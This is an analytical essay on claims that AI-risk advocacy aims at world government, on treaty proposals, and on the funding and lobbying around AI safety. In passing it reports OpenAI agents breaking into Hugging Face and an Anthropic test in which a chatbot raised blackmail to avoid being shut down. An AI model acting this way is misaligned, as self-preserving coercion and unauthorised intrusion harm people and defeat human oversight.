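Fournier gave few details of the system that would control AI worldwide, but Daniel Greenfield supplies them by quoting a real proposal. Greenfield, a fellow at the conservative American David Horowitz Freedom Center, wrote in its Front Page Magazine in September 2026 that "shady groups" are running an "anti-AI op". He says they want a deal with China "that would impose a global government and eliminate our freedoms". He accepts that people have good reasons to worry about jobs and schools, but he objects to the warnings about superintelligence and to the treaty that some of the people giving them want.

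### Greenfield's evidence

Greenfield starts with an AI safety event that Senator Bernie Sanders announced at the US Capitol, with Chinese professors who had worked on their country's AI governance. A "Pro-Human Assembly" followed, featuring Sanders, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Steve Bannon. Greenfield connects both events to the Future of Life Institute, which had also proposed a doctoral fellowship on US-China AI governance.

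Greenfield then turns to a much smaller group, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is based in Rome. Its members include Xiaohu Zhu, a researcher at Nanjing University who endorsed one of the institute's statements. The Coalition promotes a "Deal of the Century", a treaty between the United States and China. Greenfield quotes its call for a global federal organisation with "exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research, facilities, and source materials". An assembly of governments, which the Coalition calls "extensible" to climate, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and the "digital public sphere", would design the organisation. Greenfield takes the last item to mean internet censorship. He also expects China to ignore the rules, which would leave the organisation with power over America only.

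Zhu connects the institute to the Coalition only weakly, because a group isn't responsible for everything that endorsers of its statement support. Greenfield doesn't mention a more direct link. The institute once invited designs for global institutions to govern AI, and the Coalition's founder, Rufo Guerreschi, submitted one.

Greenfield then compares AI with nuclear weapons, global warming and disinformation. The method, he writes, is always to "define an urgent threat, propose global governance as the solution, and panic the public". This is the problem-reaction-solution formula, though he does not mention Hegel. The comparison is weak evidence that the AI threat is a pretext, since nuclear weapons really were an urgent threat. It also gives little reason to expect a world government. Eighty years of nuclear diplomacy have produced inspectors and arms treaties but no world government. Under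 the Paris climate agreement each country sets its own target, and the United States has left it twice.

Greenfield also questions the activists' qualifications. Guerreschi studied architecture and urban planning, and Holly Elmore worked on wild animal welfare before founding PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI research. Neither is an AI researcher, so their own estimates of the danger carry little weight, but the warnings they pass on come from researchers such as Hinton and Bengio. Greenfield dismisses those warnings as science fiction about chatbots that struggle with simple commands, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

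### The New American's charge against the technology itself

A year earlier, The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, published an article by Paul Dragu whose title calls AI "the globalists' tool for world government" (Dragu 2025). Dragu says AI itself is the tool because it lets a government watch everyone, whereas Greenfield says the tool is the warnings about AI.

Dragu's main example is China. He cites estimates of between 540 million and 700 million surveillance cameras there, and a 2018 report that the authorities had stopped nine million people from buying plane tickets because of low social credit scores. He describes spyware on the phones of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, which police read at checkpoints. He also describes American intelligence agencies buying personal data about citizens, and Western cities installing tens of thousands of cameras. Much of this is well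 documented, but it shows many governments each increasing their own power, and Dragu cites no document in which they agree to merge it.

Greenfield relies partly on the Bible for his account of the plot. His main source is John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford and a Christian apologist, who expects a final world government because he believes the Book of Revelation predicts one. Lennox compares the mark that Revelation's Beast forces on everyone with a scenario in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which an AI makes every citizen wear a bracelet that reports to the government and can kill the wearer. Tegmark's book thus helps to explain the danger, even though his institute is central to the alleged plot.

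The two writers also want different things. Greenfield says that AI is no threat "except in the wrong hands" and that governments can regulate its real dangers as they regulate other products. Dragu asks readers to restrain AI, especially where it invades privacy. A treaty limiting AI might restrict the tool that worries him, though enforcing it would also require some surveillance. Near the end of his article, he moves closer to Greenfield's view, predicting that the United Nations will propose international control of computers and say it is for people's own good.

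### What the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI asks for

On June 14, 1946, the United States proposed that a new international authority, in which no country would have a veto, control all dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The proposal was called the Baruch Plan, after the American delegate Bernard Baruch. The Soviet Union feared that it would preserve the American nuclear monopoly and rejected it, which ended the plan.

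Greenfield's reading of the Coalition is close to that of its founder, Guerreschi. In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi wrote that the 1946 plan would have created "in essence, a world federal government". He called its failure humanity's greatest missed opportunity and proposed an AI authority on the same model. An open call for his earlier project, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, described AI as "a unique opportunity to harness an immense global risk" and thereby build federal global governance. The new institutions would then serve as a model for managing other dangers.

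Guerreschi was also interested in global institutions before he took up AI. Greenfield describes his earlier venture, a $200 encryption device called Seevik that would help to create a democratic "digital public sphere" for the whole world. Guerreschi's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* later suggested an assembly to cover both AI and digital communications. His solution did come before the problem, which is the best evidence for Greenfield's theory, but it is evidence about one man's enthusiasm for world federalism. Sincere advocates often have a solution ready too, and Guerreschi published his aims under his own name.

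In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) wrote that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define an AI treaty between them. Many states would instead meet in an assembly modelled on the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, with more voting power for the strongest countries. The Coalition now wants Trump and Xi Jinping to lead, and its strategy is to persuade about a dozen people who influence Trump. Guerreschi notes that Truman's government presented the Baruch Plan on the day Trump was born.

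The Coalition has written a 356-page memo with psychological profiles of people such as Vice President JD Vance, Altman, Bannon and Pope Leo XIV, and a persuasion strategy for each. The Coalition hoped several of them would privately coordinate an approach to Trump. Suspicions of private lobbying are therefore correct, although the Coalition described the plan on public web pages while asking for donations.

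The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is also tiny. On its fundraising page, it reported spending about $7,500 a month on one full-time director and a part-time operations chief, with no office. It had raised $70,000 in total and was asking for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days. Its ten member organisations include PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which dates from 1947. Greenfield names PauseAI US instead, but Guerreschi's list has PauseAI Global.

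The Baruch comparison has influential sympathisers outside the Coalition. Guerreschi lists Bengio, Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among people who have spoken favourably of it, and says none of them belongs to the Coalition. Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", which falls well short of endorsing an organisation that could extend its powers to climate and online speech.

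### What larger groups ask for

The Future of Life Institute has a much larger public role, and its demands to the US government were mostly national. In its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, written for the Trump administration, it asked for mandatory off-switches, strict antitrust enforcement, a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion, and export controls on advanced models. Export controls would be an odd request from a group trying to merge American and Chinese power. The institute is also interested in global governance, as its call for governance designs shows. In its 2025 statement, it asks for a prohibition on superintelligence but names no body to enforce it.

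PauseAI does want an international AI body. PauseAI's *CBPAI*, a message to its volunteers, describes the Coalition's goal as an international treaty and organisation, and asks for help with it. PauseAI US wants the pause to be global and to last until people know that frontier research is safe.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. People would keep the AI applications that are already safe. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. Some other researchers have gone further and suggested allowing advanced AI development only at a single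 multinational laboratory.

Company leaders have made similar proposals. In spring 2023, Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed a superintelligence counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN secretary-general supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, expected a "less elegant" set of overlapping institutions with different jobs rather than one world body.

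Greenfield is therefore right that many advocates want international control of advanced AI, and some want a body with real enforcement powers. Whether this amounts to world government depends on the body's scope. An inspectorate for large data centres would leave taxes, courts, police and elections to each country. The Coalition's "extensible" assembly has no such limit. That word doesn't appear in the institute's recommendations or in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

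### Thiel's warning about fear

In 2025 Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, gave lectures on the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules the world before its end. According to the Phyllis Schlafly Report, a conservative commentary, he thinks the real danger is chaos in which desperate people would give up their freedom to a strongman who promises safety.

Thiel set out the political side of the argument in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, which Dragu quotes at length. Thiel said that people who talk about existential risks should also talk about the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state", because world governance is the default political answer to all the other risks. His examples were a United Nations "with real teeth" for nuclear weapons and, for AI, a government that controls every computer and logs every keystroke. He wondered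 whether this meant "going from the frying pan into the fire".

Thiel could be right without anyone plotting, since sincere, frightened people could create a tyranny by giving emergency powers to a body that later refuses to return them. Greenfield also claims that activists use the danger of AI as a pretext. Examples of institutions that outgrew their original purpose would support Thiel's warning, but Greenfield's accusation requires evidence that advocates don't believe in the danger, and he offers none. He quotes Elmore calling the public's support for a pause "a huge opportunity", but anyone who thought a pause was necessary would be glad to find that voters agreed.

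The worry about power is reasonable, and some supporters of control share it. According to New Humanist, researchers who proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models warned in their 2024 report that such monitoring could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Thiel called the proposal a blueprint for totalitarianism. Yudkowsky has even suggested airstrikes on rogue data centres.

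The claim that every keystroke would be logged exaggerates the published proposals, which mostly concern very large training runs in data centres. It might become less exaggerated over time. As researchers find ways to train capable models with less computing power, any limit on computing power would have to fall to stay effective, and inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller machines. Restrictions on research would also affect what scientists may study and publish.

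However, Thiel's argument needs a comparison with what would happen without a treaty. Guerreschi lists "authoritarian capture" among the possible results of the AI race itself, and the surveillance that Dragu describes already exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestrained race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of ending in lasting tyranny, and that the two are equally bad and cannot both happen. A treaty that cut the risk of catastrophe to 2 percent and raised the risk of tyranny to 15 percent would reduce the total from 20 percent to 17. If it raised the risk of tyranny to 20 percent instead, the total would be 22 percent, and the world would be better off without the treaty. The dispute is over the real values of these probabilities, which nobody knows.

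Thiel's remedy is to develop AI faster, so that no authoritarian power can monopolise it. This works only if several competitors stay roughly level, because if one gets far ahead, faster development will have produced the monopoly. The Coalition has listed Thiel among the people it hopes to recruit.

### Verification, limits and accountability

Greenfield's most practical objection is that China would cheat. Scher and colleagues also assume that the parties distrust each other, so they make verification a central part of their agreement. The history of arms control supports both sides. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed on-site inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, though the United States later accused Russia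 of violating it.

AI may be harder to inspect than missiles. Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI, and the same data centre can be used for both. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, suggests adding an incentive to comply. An international organisation would fund safe and beneficial uses of AI, so that every member would gain from staying in.

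*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that would restrict AI development only if serious threats, such as losing control of a system, came too close. This answers people who think such threats are decades away, since the treaty would place little burden on them until then. But some body would have to decide when the condition was met, and it would hold the kind of power that worries Thiel.

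Accountability is the weakest part of the Coalition's case. Guerreschi admits that the 1946 plan lacked checks and balances and direct elections to a world parliament. He also understands why some people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that led to an "authoritarian dystopia". He answers that a good treaty must reduce the concentration of power, and the Coalition's memo devotes about a dozen pages to enforcement that would prevent both outcomes. Still, "exclusive control" held by a body without vetoes is a lot of power, and extra votes for the strongest states would do little to reassure the others. New Humanist lists ordinary safeguards that would help more, such as public debate, judicial review and expiry clauses. A treaty that lapsed unless national parliaments renewed it would be much harder to turn into a permanent government.

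### What governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, the same month as Greenfield's article. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), listed two results on AI: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in describing both. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

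The channel is a hotline, and neither government has given up any authority to it. Lee Jae-min, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks it is worthwhile but notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would require a call or what information the two sides would share. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained enemies for another quarter of a century.

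In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. After the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

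The US position on global AI rules has been hostile throughout. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a critical analysis on an international-law blog, described the administration's policy as national dominance and "anti-governance". Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On September 8, Bessent had ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The think tank's own proposals for talks with China begin with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.

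In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Other outlets reported a different word, including Business Standard in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In either version, Trump rejected the premise of the treaty, which the United States would have to lead.

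These events show that an AI world government is not very likely, at least for now. They are weaker evidence of what the Coalition wants, since a group can fail to get what it asks for. Xi has called for global AI governance for years, and the Coalition calls Trump "the bottleneck". Its organisers treated the year's first Trump-Xi summit as their critical opportunity, and by the end of November the two leaders had met three times without negotiating a treaty.

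The list of supporters also fits badly with a left-wing plan for world government. Greenfield names Sanders, Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, but also Bannon, who has spent much of his career attacking globalists. Rice and Bannon could both sign the 2025 statement because it left open who would enforce the prohibition. People who sign a statement endorse only its text, so a mixed list cannot rule out that an organiser has further aims. But anyone hiding a plan for world government would be taking a strange risk by inviting Bannon, who would have good reason to expose it. The Coalition, whose plan is public, still lists him among the people it hopes will champion the treaty to Trump.

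## The claim that billionaires manufactured public fear of AI

Some groups that warn about AI have far more money than the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed that money for Americans' distrust of the technology. In a post on X, he called the groups' network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe.

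In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reports that Sacks argued Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence that the campaign had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

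A billion dollars is a fair estimate of what the donors had given. But only a small part of it paid for messages to the general public, and Sacks had little evidence that those messages caused the distrust.

### How Nirit Weiss-Blatt reached the total

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In a Techdirt review of 2023, Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on AI existential risk since 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it is a major funder of AI safety work. She drew the grant figures from the movement's websites and from public databases such as Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.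 The rest came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud.

A later count gave $883 million. Weiss-Blatt then learned that the Future of Life Institute had turned a gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, into $665 million. In a post that *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, has preserved, she added this to both earlier counts and concluded that the real total was "over $1 Billion". By the end of 2024, in Techdirt's *2024*, her figure was $1.6 billion. She had also raised her estimate for Open Philanthropy from $735 million to about $780 million, and the numbers fit (in millions of dollars):

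$$883 + 665 + (780 - 735) = 1{,}593$$

Sacks's figure was lower than the latest one from his source. If this reconstruction is right, all donors other than Open Philanthropy and the institute's cryptocurrency benefactor together account for only about $148 million.

The $665 million doesn't belong in the same sum as the rest. The other figures are grants that donors paid out, while this one is a gift that the institute received and could keep for years, and money still in an endowment has not yet been used to influence the public. Without the gift, the total is about $930 million over eleven years, or roughly $85 million a year.

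### What the money paid for

Weiss-Blatt's figure for Open Philanthropy combines three of its headings: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". She considers them different names for the same activity, although only the first mentions AI.

Even the grants under the AI heading fund very different kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's own list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for the running costs of Timaeus, a technical research group, $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps, and $461,069 for an organisation that runs a fellowship in European technology policy. Only the last has much to do with influencing governments, and none is for advertising. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 for safety work. If Weiss-Blatt counted everything the foundation gave for AI safety, the "propaganda money"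 includes that grant to OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, now funds political campaigns on the other side.

Some of the money paid for mass communication. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had given $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that make animated explainers. She thinks they target children, and she quotes Rational Animations telling its funder that a video would work better if viewers could easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole". Together, the two grants are about 1.5 percent of the $780 million. The share spent on reaching the public is at least that, since grants to think tanks and journalists can also reach it indirectly, but the two grants total far less than a billion-dollar publicity campaign would cost.

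The totals have grown quickly since then. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a compilation on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending at $400 million in 2025 and forecast about $1 billion for 2026. One foundation may spend in one year what Sacks attributed to the whole network. The bulletin also forecast $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, so some of the money for AI safety now comes from the industry Sacks was defending.

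### Tallinn's grants and the Anthropic investments

Tallinn publishes his grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding for 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of the list, estimated that 86 percent of it went to AI. Several of the recipients try to influence policy or the public:

| Recipient | Work | Recommended | Of which matching pledge |
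|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI development | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls and policy advocacy | $1,635,000 | none |
| Palisade Research | Tests and demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Tarbell Center | Fellowships and grants for AI journalists | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| Encode AI | Campaigns for AI legislation | $516,000 | none |

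A group receives a matching pledge only if it raises money from other donors, which Tallinn's fund says should make the group more independent. The list also includes $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Twelve evaluators advised Tallinn on the grants, three of them anonymously. Two of the named evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the fund recommended $1.6 million. Nearly all of that came from a separate panel on which neither sat. This overlap is visible mainly because the fund published the details.

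Both donors were also early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's $124 million first funding round in 2021 and contributed $25 million of it, according to Salon (2024), and Moskovitz took part in the same round. Salon's writer asked why anyone who expects the race to advanced AI to kill everyone would finance one of the competitors. Moskovitz has answered that he invested to promote safety and that any returns will go back into his philanthropy. That may be true, since a donor who thinks the race will happen anyway may want a careful company in it. But the investments also gave the two largest individual backers of AI safety groups a stake in a company that could gain from the rules those groups propose. That stake is worth mentioning when quoting the groups as independent critics of the industry.

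### The earlier version, about Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* had made a narrower claim about the same donors, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had "effectively created" the year before, with nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for advanced AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

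A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for fellows in government, and groups such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund them. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought fellows should not work on laws in which their funders have an interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby placing foreign-policy experts in Congress through a foundation that looked independent.

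Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that Horizon did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but also welcomed "ideological diversity". Politico also obtained an email from Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study AI risk. Alstott had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal was not final and that its funders do not influence its conclusions.

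The critics in Politico's story feared that the donors would help the largest AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors, and that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Two years later, Sacks accused the same donors of damaging the industry. Both accusations could be partly true, because rules can help one company and harm another, but they can't both describe the main effect of the money.

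Other outlets repeated the story in more sinister language. Within days, Fortune (2023) wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence", and Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) described the money as "laundered" through Horizon. Yet Politico got much of its information from Horizon's own website. The real problems were the funders' close ties to AI companies and their refusal to give a current figure for the funding. Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said the amount was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

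### Influencers and journalists

For most of this period, the donors concentrated on experts and officials. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion of the 2023 story, cited Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who had complained that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause for fear of losing their influence with AI companies. If she was right, some of the donors were avoiding the kind of campaign that Sacks later accused them of running.

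AI safety groups have since changed their approach. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who make online videos. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received only about 8,000 views in two years, but one paid collaboration with a popular creator brought 1.6 million.

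Some of the methods are sensational. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a chatbot that, during a test at Anthropic, raised the option of blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off. The video did badly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from the research paper, and it drew 10 million views. Creators don't always agree with their sponsors, however. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

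The newsletter This Week in Startups summarized the Post's story under a headline that used Sacks's phrase, *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*. The Post's reporting supports Sacks better than his own evidence did, because it documents money going directly into persuasion. But much of this activity began in 2025 and 2026, so it can't explain the distrust Americans felt before then.

The donors also support journalists. The Tarbell Center pays early-career reporters to work for several months in newsrooms, including those of Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. Dossier's hostile *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* estimated that Tarbell spends more than $7,600 on each article it funds. Donor control over the stories would be a serious matter,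 but Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) found that the fellows worked under their host newsrooms' editors and had complete editorial independence. Some of their work favoured AI, and some criticised Anthropic. Tani still advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters whose salaries come from a group with a position on the subject.

### Industry money

The industry has built its own network, mainly to win elections. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but must report its donors. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), and in April 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen,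 Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported another $25 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

*New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026) reported that Sacks was also championing Innovation Council Action, which would spend more than $100 million to help candidates who favour deregulation. The Post called it a super PAC, but Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that it is registered as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that generally does not have to name its donors. Weiss-Blatt therefore could not have added up its funding as she did the effective altruists' grants, most of which were on public websites.

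In April 2026, the committees that support AI safeguards were much smaller than the industry's. Axios found that Public First PAC had just under $500,000 in hand and that Jobs and Democracy PAC had about $1 million left after spending some $1.6 million on one congressional primary and nearly $470,000 on another. The industry was therefore ahead in election money, while safety donors spent far more on research and nonprofits. Comparing the two totals directly would be misleading, because one covers political spending and the other includes grants for work such as mathematics.

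Some of the industry's advertising barely mentions AI. An affiliate of Leading the Future paid for an ad that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior" who would support technology investment to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). A voter who saw the ad would have had no reason to think that AI regulation was at stake.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI suspected that the billionaire Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was secretly behind its critics. It issued subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received two in early August, one for the organisation and one for himself. *These nonprofits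 lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that two weeks later, a man brought legal papers in the evening to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which had published a long report on OpenAI.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the demands as routine. According to The Decoder, he said Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and links to competitors. OpenAI also asked The Midas Project for all its communications with journalists, which goes well beyond finding out whether Musk had paid for its work.

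The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had financed AI safety advocacy before. Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023 that he had supplied nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds. But a past donation to one group is poor evidence that he was directing seven others. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, The Midas Project had said Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which was also subpoenaed, said her organisation criticised OpenAI out of its own interest in philanthropy, because OpenAI had accumulated its assets for a charitable purpose. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news about the subpoena, and suggested this could silence a small group as effectively as intimidation.

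A court can order people to produce records that a journalist would never see, which gives anyone who suspects hidden coordination a way to check. OpenAI could have tested its theory with a narrow request for records of payments and instructions from Musk. By asking for everything, it made its critics' explanation, that it wanted to intimidate them, easier to believe.

### From money to public opinion

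Sacks is right only if the donors' money paid for messages, the messages reached a large part of the public, and they made people who heard them more distrustful. He gave a figure for the money and a poll result, but almost no evidence connecting them. The difference between China and the United States could have many other causes, including state control of the Chinese press and different experiences of economic growth. A better test would compare Americans who had seen the sponsored messages with similar Americans who had not.

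A further difficulty for the claim is that the public seems to worry less about extinction than about other harms from AI. Weiss-Blatt's original half-billion figure excluded money for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, because she wanted to measure spending on extinction risk. Yet Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job loss. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job loss and damage to human relationships. Seismic has no obvious reason to understate public concern about existential risk.

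Weiss-Blatt seems to agree. A post from her newsletter that appears in Reletter's directory listing *AI PANIC* refers to years of extinction narratives that "failed to resonate with the public". If they did fail, the research Sacks cited is evidence against his conclusion. She also believes the groups are now changing their message to suit what people already fear, which could make them more effective.

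Money did help people hear the warnings. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, and Weiss-Blatt estimated that the foundation supplied over 90 percent of the center's funds. The statement would probably have had less coverage if the center had lacked staff to draft it, collect signatures and call reporters. But Hinton and Bengio could get press coverage without a grant, and the center's funding doesn't affect whether their reasons for signing were good. People usually fund causes they already believe in, so a grant is weak evidence that anyone is pretending to be worried.

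The same mistake occurs among people who want AI regulated. In August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that about 200 of them had been posting about American AI and energy policy. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, confused the two figures when he told Deseret News (2026) that the number was "probably 200,000" and that China meant to win the AI race by persuading Americans to oppose data centres.

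The Chinese operation was real. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described a group of users, probably in China, who posed as Americans and generated posts criticising data centres. The operators were trying to exploit Americans' existing worries about electricity prices and water. But DiResta, who used to study such networks at Stanford, wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She notes that OpenAI found no sign of the posts spreading much beyond the operation's own accounts. In 2022, her team examined 705,864 tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks and found that about 84 percent had no likes. Her test also applies to ControlAI's sponsored videos, which certainly reached people, though a view count doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

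### Undisclosed influence

The Chinese campaign is a clear example of covert influence, because the operators hid their identities and invented fake people. An industry group has been caught doing something similar. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported in June 2026 that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC, had admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous X accounts. The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts. Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign, also linked to the super PAC, that paid influencers to spread messages against China. Transformer is not neutral, since the Tarbell Center appears to be its publisher, but its report rests on the group's own admission.

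None of the reporting on the safety groups describes fake accounts, and their failures have mostly been failures to disclose funding. In October 2025, NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits without telling readers that Tarbell was paying the story's author, or that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC added a note after OpenAI complained. OpenAI was right about the omission, but it did not make the story false. Weiss-Blatt also reports that the institute partly funded the public campaign of Tristan Harris, a well-known technology critic, and that this became known only later. People need to see the funder's name in the sponsored video or grant-funded article itself, because very few of them will search a foundation's database.

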